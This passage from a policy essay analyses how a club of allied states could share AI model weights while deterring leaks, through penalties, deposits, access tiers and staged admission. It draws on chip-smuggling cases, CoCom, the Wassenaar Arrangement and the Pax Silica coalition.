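| February 2026 | Applied Materials, for $126 million of chip-making equipment sent through a Korean subsidiary | $252 million civil penalty |
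| March 2026 | Three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme | One pleaded guilty in October, while the company's co-founder denies the charges |

Newsio's *U.S. uncovers scheme to reroute Nvidia GPUs worth $160 million to China* (2025) reported the December case, and AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported the October plea.

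Applied Materials paid a penalty of twice the value of the equipment. If it had made a 30% profit on the sale (an invented figure), or about $38 million, the penalty would deter a similar company that thought its chance of being punished was above 15%. A penalty of twice the sale may therefore be large enough to deter an established manufacturer, which is easy to find and has assets to seize. It is less useful against a front company that closes as soon as the chips arrive, so the threat of prison for the people behind it matters more.

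Enforcement hasn't stopped the smuggling. Greg Thomas, whose company monitors grey markets for chips, told Gerut that the controls had made advanced chips scarce and therefore extremely profitable to smuggle. Catching some smugglers may make the chips even scarcer, which would raise G for the rest. The number of cases is growing, but that could reflect either more smuggling or better detection.

Sellers' own checks may have prevented more leakage. Prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy 750 servers, most of them containing restricted chips, for $170 million by pretending the buyers were in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped that purchase, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed.

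### What the Nvidia hearing established

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China. He had long denied this and was publicly acknowledging it for the first time, according to MPR News' *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said the computers were diverted further down the supply chain, among customers' customers.

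The hearing did not establish who was responsible. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Huang testified that the company had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look inside all its boxes of equipment, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. These answers may be incomplete, because Nvidia's chief lawyer had given House investigators a conflicting account the day before (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

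Huang described two changes at Nvidia: software called Fleet Intelligence that helps locate chips after they are sold, and new posts to oversee compliance and national security. But he acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept the software. A club could make such tracking a condition of receiving chips, since a buyer that plans to divert them has the most reason to refuse it.

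### Members the club can't afford to lose

One objection is that the most valuable members will escape punishment. Toshiba's customers had a reason to defend it, and Norway had a reason to protect Kongsberg, a state-owned arms company. According to King's College London, Kongsberg's links to the Norwegian state made investigators reluctant to investigate further.

Sanctions are less credible when they would also hurt the stock market. If Nvidia belonged to a club and leaked, for example, punishing it could lower its share price and pull down the wider market. The other members would have to expect political pressure to soften or lift the sanctions.

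One response is to choose a penalty that the club would be more willing to impose. Suppose the club needs a partner so badly that it would carry out an expulsion only 20% of the time. With d at 0.3, the partner's expected loss from expulsion is 2.7 units. Under a three-year suspension, the partner would lose 12.2 units instead of 45, but if the club imposed it 90% of the time, the expected loss would be 3.3. The milder penalty deters slightly more, though neither expected loss comes close to a gain of 10.

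Each member could also pay a deposit on joining and lose it for leaking. Adding a deposit of 25 units to the suspension would raise the expected penalty to just over 10. Taking the deposit does not hurt the other members, so they have less reason to hesitate over it. Forfeited deposits should go into a fund for security improvements, because members who could keep the money would have a motive to find a partner guilty.

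If the club still can't meet the deterrence condition, it should reduce the gain from leaking, G, by sharing less. Giving members network access to a model instead of its weights might cut a leaker's gain from 10 units to 3, and then the suspension alone would be enough. The club can also line up other suppliers before it needs them. The Pentagon had to find new suppliers for the F-35 after removing Turkey from the program.

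### Penalties that start automatically

Punishing a member for a leak doesn't recover the secret. The Soviet Union kept the milling machines it had obtained, and disputed estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Punishment can therefore look like a second loss, because the club also gives up that member's contributions. Members who foresee that the club will be tempted to forgive a leak have less reason to fear its threats.

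The club can reduce the temptation by setting the penalty in advance and having it take effect unless members vote to stop it. Suppose nine uninvolved members vote, and each has a 90% chance of favouring punishment, independently of the others. If all nine must agree to punish, the club acts only 39% of the time, and the threat of expulsion is worth about 5.2 units. If the penalty takes effect by default and only a majority can stop it, the club acts more than 99.9% of the time. The difference would be smaller in practice because allies share interests and put pressure on each other, so their votes aren't independent. The accused member shouldn't vote under either rule.

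The ban on selling F-35s to Turkey is somewhat automatic. Congress tied it to Turkey's possession of the S-400, and in October 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the sale could not go ahead until Turkey met the legal conditions, even though Trump wanted it to. The 2020 sanctions were less automatic, since American law required them when the S-400s began to arrive in July 2019, but Washington took about 17 months to impose them.

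An automatic penalty needs a trigger that no interested party controls. An independent panel could decide, within a fixed period, whether a leak happened and who was responsible. The penalty would then apply unless the members decided to stop it. The panel will sometimes be wrong, so members need a quick way to appeal, and the first steps should be reversible.

### Making it safe to report a leak

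Harsh penalties can also lead members to hide leaks. In the original example, a member that discovers an accidental leak and keeps quiet faces an expected penalty of 12.15 units. If the club would expel it for reporting the leak, reporting brings a certain loss of 45 units, so it stays silent. The club then loses the chance to change keys, repair the flaw or warn other members.

A member that promptly discloses a leak should therefore receive a much lighter penalty. It would lose 4.5 units from a one-year suspension, well below the 12.15 it risks by keeping quiet. To qualify, it should have to report the leak within a fixed time of discovering it and give investigators its records. It should lose the concession if it leaves out anything important.

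But the club can't offer the same terms to a government that leaks on purpose. Such a government could sell the weights for a gain of 10 units, confess the next day, serve its suspension and still be 5.5 better off. The club should limit leniency for deliberate leakers to people and companies that expose a larger scheme, and should make them give up what they gained.

The club should offer informants within members' companies a legal reward and protection from reprisals. In one account of the Toshiba case, an employee of the trading company that arranged the sale threatened to reveal it unless somebody paid him. When nobody did, he wrote to CoCom, probably in late 1985. A reward and protection might have led him to report the sale sooner, and for honest reasons. They would also discourage future leakers by raising d.

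### Acting before the proof is complete

Investigations into leaks can take years. The American inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024 and had produced no public charges by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Delay weakens the penalty, because the leaker keeps its membership benefits in the meantime and discounts a loss that is years away. If the club expels a leaker two years late, the expected penalty in the original example falls from 12.15 units to 9.84, slightly less than the gain of 10.

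The club could respond by accepting weaker evidence, but it might then punish innocent members. If f is the chance that a loyal member gets the same penalty by mistake, staying loyal is no longer safe, and the deterrence condition becomes

(d − f) × c × S ≥ G

Suppose that accepting weaker evidence raises d, the chance of identifying a leaker, from 0.3 to 0.4, but also raises f, the chance of wrongly blaming a loyal member, from zero to 0.2. With c at 0.9, the difference in expected penalty between leaking and staying loyal falls from 12.15 units to 8.1. The club would catch a larger share of leakers, but its sanctions would deter fewer members from leaking.

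The club should suspend access on reasonable suspicion but wait for stronger proof before imposing a permanent penalty. It can also punish conduct that is easier to prove than a leak. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed without proof of smuggling, after inspections met resistance. Similarly, the club could suspend any member that refuses an agreed inspection, deletes its access records or misses the deadline for reporting an incident.

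Giving each member a slightly different copy of the weights would also help, because investigators could then trace a leaked copy to the member it came from. But a capable thief might remove the differences, and tracing the copy wouldn't show whether the member sold it or lost it. The agreement should also allow penalties many years after a leak, so that a slow inquiry doesn't finish too late to punish those responsible, as happened with some of Kongsberg's employees.

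### Separating victims from leakers

The club should treat a member that lost a file to a foreign spy agency differently from one that sold it. Punishing the victim does little to deter the thief and gives other victims a reason to keep quiet. But the club can't forgive every reported theft, because a deliberate leaker would then stage one. If half of all deliberate leakers could pass off their leaks as thefts, c would fall by half, and in the original example leaking would be worthwhile.

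The club should therefore base its response on what the auditors can check.

| What the investigation finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The member met the agreed standard, kept its records and reported the theft promptly | A pause while it makes repairs, with help from the club and no fine |
| It neglected required security | A fine, and suspension until it passes a new audit, with a reduction for prompt disclosure |
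| An employee or company deliberately leaked against the government's wishes | Prosecution at home, and suspension of the company |
| The government ordered or knowingly allowed the leak | Loss of the deposit and a long suspension or expulsion, with no leniency |

A member that suffers a theft may lose access for a while even if it was not at fault, because the theft is evidence that its leak risk is higher than the club thought, and the thief may still be in its network. The club should describe the suspension as a precaution and state what will end it, or members will fear it as much as a punishment.

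When a company is at fault, its own government should normally act first. Wrubel argued that the United States should hold back its sanctions unless Japan's response proved inadequate. Waiting respects the government's authority and lets it show that it takes the agreement seriously. But governments may also have something to hide. The Norwegian police report found that trade ministry officials had destroyed many important documents about the sales. The club should therefore give the government a deadline to act and let outside investigators see the evidence. If the government misses the deadline or blocks the investigators, the club should hold it responsible as well as the company.

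## Adding members in stages

A club with audits, enclaves and penalties in place must still decide how quickly to admit partners, and in what order. It knows least about them at the start, and it can't take back weights or training methods from a partner it later regrets admitting. It should therefore start with few members, give newcomers only access it can withdraw, and share more with them as the evidence about them improves.

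### From a small core to wider access

The core should be the few members that already hold the most sensitive material or supply something the others can't replace. They should write the rules before there is an applicant they want to favour, and they should audit one another first.

Everyone else starts at the lightest access tier. In the earlier invented example, a borrowed log-in caused the club 6 units of damage and stolen weights caused 120. Twenty partners that use a model over a network therefore add about the same expected loss as one partner that holds its own copy, if each partner is equally likely to leak. The club can be fairly generous with network access but should be much slower to grant the tiers after it.

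| Access | What the partner must do first | What the club can do if the partner later fails |
|---|---|---|
| Use over a network, with a low quota | Pass the legal checks and name every user | Close the accounts |
| Supervised testing, and jobs in enclaves abroad | Pass a full audit and report a staged theft on time | Refuse its jobs |
| Weights in an enclave on its own soil | Pass a second audit by a different team and accept joint guarding | Erase the keys |
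| Its own copy of the weights, or the training methods | Follow the rules for two more years and pay a deposit | Withhold later models |

The wait before the last row is the longest because demoting a member no longer works at that stage. Many partners should never reach it, since they can do what they need with less access.

A promotion should also lapse after a fixed time, say two years, unless a new audit renews it. Otherwise, officials have to accuse an ally of something in order to demote it, and they will put that off. If the promotion expires by default, the ally has to make the case for keeping it.

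The club should admit candidates in batches, perhaps once a year. Auditors can then judge several candidates against the same standard, and the club has time to watch each group before admitting the next. But governments may bargain over a batch as a package. Greece, for example, threatened to block the European Union's eastward enlargement of 2004 unless Cyprus could join too. Voting on each candidate separately makes such deals harder but won't prevent them.

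After a serious incident, the club should stop all promotions until it knows whether the cause was one member's failing or something every member shares. Even one leak can greatly change the estimate of p. Suppose a club of ten thinks, as in an earlier example, that p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%. If a leak occurs in the first year, the chance that p is 0.9% rises from 50% to about 90%. At 0.9%, a 10% risk budget allows only 11 members, so a club that had planned to grow to 20 should change its plans.

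Conditions work best before a member is promoted to the next stage. Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007 with unfinished reforms to their courts and their efforts against corruption. The European Commission kept monitoring both countries and did not formally close the process until 2023. It could still criticise them, and it withheld some money, but it could no longer delay their entry, which had been its strongest threat.

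### What a trial period reveals

A partner that spends a year at a low tier without leaking has proved very little. For a candidate that passed the audit in the earlier example, such a year lowers the expected p only from 1.0% to 0.95%.

The club learns much more from small failures, which happen often enough to count. Suppose a weak partner has a 50% chance of missing a security deadline in any quarter, and a sound one has a 10% chance (these figures are also invented). If the partner meets all four deadlines in a year, the chance that it is weak falls from 5.3% to 0.5%, and its expected p falls to about 0.55%. The club should set frequent, checkable tasks during the trial, such as removing the accounts of departed staff within a day. It shouldn't expel every partner that misses a deadline, since about a third of sound partners would miss at least one in the year.

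The club can't learn much about intent from any of this, because a government that plans to pass the weights to someone else has good reason to meet its deadlines until it has the weights. The club still depends on legal checks and penalties against such a partner.

### One club, checked step by step

The club-size formula shows how each safeguard changes the admission decision. The example below has a risk budget of 10% over one year, and all its inputs are invented.

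| What the club has done | Leak risk of each member (p) | Largest club | Chance of a leak at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% | 4 | 9.3% |
| Admitted only partners that passed an audit | 1.0% | 10 | 9.6% |
| Added enclaves and sanctions that halve the remaining risk | 0.5% | 21 | 10.0% |
| Counted a 5% risk of a shared flaw (q) | 0.5% | 10 | 9.6% |

Without checks, the club should refuse a fifth member, however useful it looks, because admitting it would raise the chance of a leak to 11.4%.

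Once the club has audits, it can admit its fifth through tenth members, provided they pass. About 76% of candidates do, so the club needs roughly 13 candidates to fill ten places. The founders must pass too, though they may find an audit humiliating. If the original four exempt themselves and keep a leak risk of 2.4% each, adding even one audited partner brings the total risk to 10.2%, which exceeds the club's risk budget.

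Enclaves and sanctions then seem to make room for 11 more members, but that number depends heavily on how well they work. If they removed a quarter of the remaining risk instead of half, the limit would be 13 members, not 21. The club should have some evidence of how much the risk falls, such as the results of attempted break-ins, before it fills those places.

The shared flaw eliminates all 11 added places. A club that had already grown to 21 members would have a 14.5% chance of a leak and would have to demote more than half of them to return to its budget. Few clubs would do that, so a club should estimate q before it expands.

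If the shared flaw comes from the enclaves themselves, adding them hasn't enlarged the club, since audits alone already allowed ten members. Enclaves would make room for an eleventh only if q were below 4.9%. If sanctions cut p to 0.8% without enclaves, the club could hold 13 members, compared with only ten if it used enclaves. An added safeguard therefore doesn't always make a larger club possible, though the club might still want enclaves for a host it distrusts.

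The applicants left over don't have to leave. They can stay at a lighter tier, which has its own, looser risk budget.

### Why the order of entry matters

The formula treats the club's rules as fixed, but new members usually get a vote on them. Many worry that the more states join an international agreement, the less it can require of each. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) examined admission standards and the order and speed in which states enter, which scholars had neglected. They argued that a group can maintain deeper cooperation by starting with the states keenest to cooperate and adding the others in sequence than by admitting them all at once.

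In a hypothetical example, seven states prefer security levels of 9, 8, 8, 5, 4, 4 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the strictest. If all seven found the club together and decide by majority, they settle on 5, the middle preference. If the three strictest states found it, they settle on 8. The other four must then accept 8 or stay out. They will join if what the club shares is worth more to them than the extra security costs.

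What happens next depends on the voting rule. Under a simple majority, the four newcomers can outvote the founders and lower the standard to 5, so the founders have gained only a delay. If lowering the standard takes two-thirds of the votes, the newcomers need five and have four, so the standard stays at 8. Admitting members in stages may therefore fail to preserve a club's security rules if a bare majority can rewrite them.

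The argument assumes that founders know which states are strict, but a lax state that wants the material will claim to be strict too. Audits help founders tell them apart. The argument also assumes that the club has something outsiders want badly enough to accept rules they dislike. If open models catch up with the club's own, the states that prefer 4 will stay out, or join only if the founders relax the standard.

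The political scientist Michael Gilligan raised a different objection in 2004, arguing that broad and deep agreements conflict because, in the models, every member must adopt the same policy. If members can accept different levels of obligation, a lax newcomer needn't weaken anybody else's commitments. Access tiers allow this, since a partner with modest security can use an AI model over a network while the core members keep their own rules for its weights. But members that hold copies of the same weights still need a common minimum level of security, because a spy agency can target the least secure of them.

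Other critics would start with every government and a weak agreement, hoping that governments that work together will come to want a stronger one. This could work for exchanging test methods, where a disappointing partner would do the others little harm. It is a bad way to share model weights, because the club would face its greatest risks while waiting for its members' attitudes to change.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

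CoCom, an export control club, grew slowly from a handful of states in 1949 to 17 members four decades later. Any member could veto another's sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc. The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994.

The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996 with 33 founding states, including Russia, and grew to 42 when India joined in December 2017. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods and tell one another about some of their sales and refusals. Each government decides whether to allow an export, and no other member can veto the decision.

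The larger club is clearly looser, but probably not mainly because of its size. CoCom's members faced a common enemy and depended on American protection, and both conditions had weakened by the time they designed its successor. They also invited Russia, the main target of the old controls, which was unlikely to accept a veto over its own arms sales. CoCom was also less strict in practice than its rules required, because members granted one another exceptions and some companies, such as Toshiba Machine, evaded the controls.

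The two clubs offer better evidence of how a veto's effect changes as membership grows. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of objecting to any proposal, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one objection is then 58% with 17 members and 88% with 42. In CoCom, an objection stopped a sale, so adding members made the controls stricter. In Wassenaar, members must all agree before they add an item to the control lists, so an objection stops a new restriction, and adding members makes the controls looser.

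Wassenaar has run into this problem. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Western governments complained that Russia was blocking updates to the control lists. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several others introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making technology without waiting for the whole group to agree.

An AI club should therefore require broad agreement to promote a partner or relax a rule, but much less agreement to suspend access. It should settle these voting rules while it is small, because a member that benefits from a veto is unlikely to vote to give it up.

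### The growth of Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American-led coalition meant to secure the supply chains behind AI, has grown much faster than CoCom did. Seven states signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The following month, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads it, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined and that India would be next. India signed in February, sooner than Bhandari (2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*) had expected.

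The State Department announced the largest batch, nine new parties, at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU on the same day, as its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries by then, plus the EU and Taiwan, so the coalition had grown from seven parties to 26 in a little over six months.

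Helberg described the candidates as "capable partners" with unique strengths. Those strengths are a sensible basis for choosing members of a supply chain, where a country matters because it refines a mineral or runs a port, but they don't show whether the country can keep secrets.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* doesn't set a security test either. It is about two pages long and contains no audit, no penalty and no procedure for admitting or removing members. Its signatories use verbs such as "recognize", "believe" and "encourage", and on security they say they understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies for protecting sensitive technology. According to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the European Commission has confirmed that the text isn't legally binding.

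A government can't leak anything by signing a political statement, so fast growth on these terms isn't reckless in itself. The risk would come from treating a signature as proof of good security. The declaration includes a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology and lists leading AI models among the areas for partnership. If 26 parties all held a model's weights and wanted to stay within a 10% annual risk budget, each would have to keep its own annual leak risk to about 0.4%, even if they had no security flaw in common. The other parties couldn't learn from the admission process whether a party met that figure.

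On 15 November 2026 a smaller group of ten states went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, at what the State Department called a founders' retreat. The ten were the seven original signatories and the three that had joined by February. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably sign within days. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), expected the European Commission to sign that week as well. An article published in China on 25 November still referred to the United States and nine others.

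The new declaration is more directly about leakage. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which relays a report from the Indian news agency ANI, it covers technologies, including knowledge as well as goods and software, whose theft or illicit transfer could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of national policies and propose five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

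ANI's account, which closely follows the State Department's release, mentions no audits of members and no penalties for leaks. ANI may have left out a clause, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also found that the declaration doesn't specify how its signatories will carry out their commitments or how anyone can evaluate the results. According to the declaration, "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". A lapse by one member also weakens the security of the others, and the members seem to have no agreed way to detect lapses.

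Pax Silica's most concrete verification plan is for cargo. In August the State Department invited bids, offering up to $50 million, for a system that would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to identify risky ones, starting in Panama. Bean suggests that such tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. It would not help with model weights, which don't have to travel as cargo.

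The ten signatories could still become the core of a staged club. They are few enough to audit one another, and the security working group could write an entry standard and apply it to them first. So far, though, they differ from the other members in that they joined early. If Germany or the Netherlands has better security than one of the ten, the current arrangement provides no way to show it.

### The dispute over growth

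Both the arithmetic and the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom support a small core. But the safest partners may not be the ones the club needs. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* points to ASML, the Dutch company that controls a bottleneck in the machinery for making advanced chips. The Netherlands did not sign Pax Silica until June, and a chip coalition without it would have had an obvious gap. A small club can fill such a gap by trading with outsiders, since it can buy the Dutch machines it needs without giving the Dutch government a set of model weights.

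Bean argues for a broad coalition because no country can secure the whole supply chain alone, and governments that see no clear benefit from the coalition may choose less secure AI from elsewhere. Bean concedes that critics call Pax Silica unfocused and inconsistent, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico, and that it has produced few tangible results. The benefits Bean has in mind are mainly investment, infrastructure and training, which a coalition can offer to 26 parties, or to 50, without sharing anything that would do much harm if it leaked.

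The two sides are therefore arguing partly about different benefits, and a broad alliance with a small club inside it would give each most of what it wants. The arrangement will come under strain when outer members ask to join the inner club, because some will have given land, minerals or political support and will expect more than a network account in return. A published standard gives the club an impersonal reason to refuse them, but only if it has applied the same standard to its core members.

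China objects to the whole idea. On 16 November its Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries shouldn't draw lines by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* adds that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' companies of markets.

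The economic argument deserves more attention than it usually gets in Washington. It is strongest against a declaration that covers ports and power networks, where exclusion costs a lot and protects few secrets. It is much weaker against a club that guards the weights of a model good at finding software flaws, since any state would want to keep such weights from a rival's spy agency. Such a club can't honestly promise that China could join by passing an audit, but it can still publish its entry standard and share findings about dangerous model behaviour with outsiders.

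Smaller states worry instead that they will come to depend on the strongest member. This worry is old. Kahler (1992) recounts in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* that the United States itself opposed selective arrangements after 1945, partly because people believed such arrangements gave the powerful more leverage over the weak. France has described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited by Tao. Ding Chun, of Fudan University in Shanghai, told Tao that Europe might face American legal constraints on chips and AI equipment and have to buy more American products. Global Times has an interest in this message, but Anthropic's foreign users did lose access overnight in June.

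Some governments join anyway because refusing also has drawbacks. Asia Times judged that Japan and South Korea signed partly to keep the Trump administration happy, though they also gained support for their own chip projects. In the Philippines, the burden falls more on local communities. Maxwell reports that more than 70 organisations oppose a planned industrial hub there, which they fear will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

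A small state outside the club would often depend on foreign AI just as much and have no say in the rules. This is the usual reply, but it should satisfy a partner only if membership really gives it a say, which a non-binding declaration doesn't. The club could promise a notice period before it withdraws access for any reason other than a security emergency, let partners keep using older models after a dispute, and give them votes on the entry standard. Partners would believe these promises because they limit the core members' freedom of action.

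Partners can also improve their own bargaining position. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe bargains weakly because it lacks a coherent semiconductor policy, even though it has ASML. If European governments negotiated their access together and made ASML's machines part of the bargain, they could ask for much better terms than any of them would get alone.
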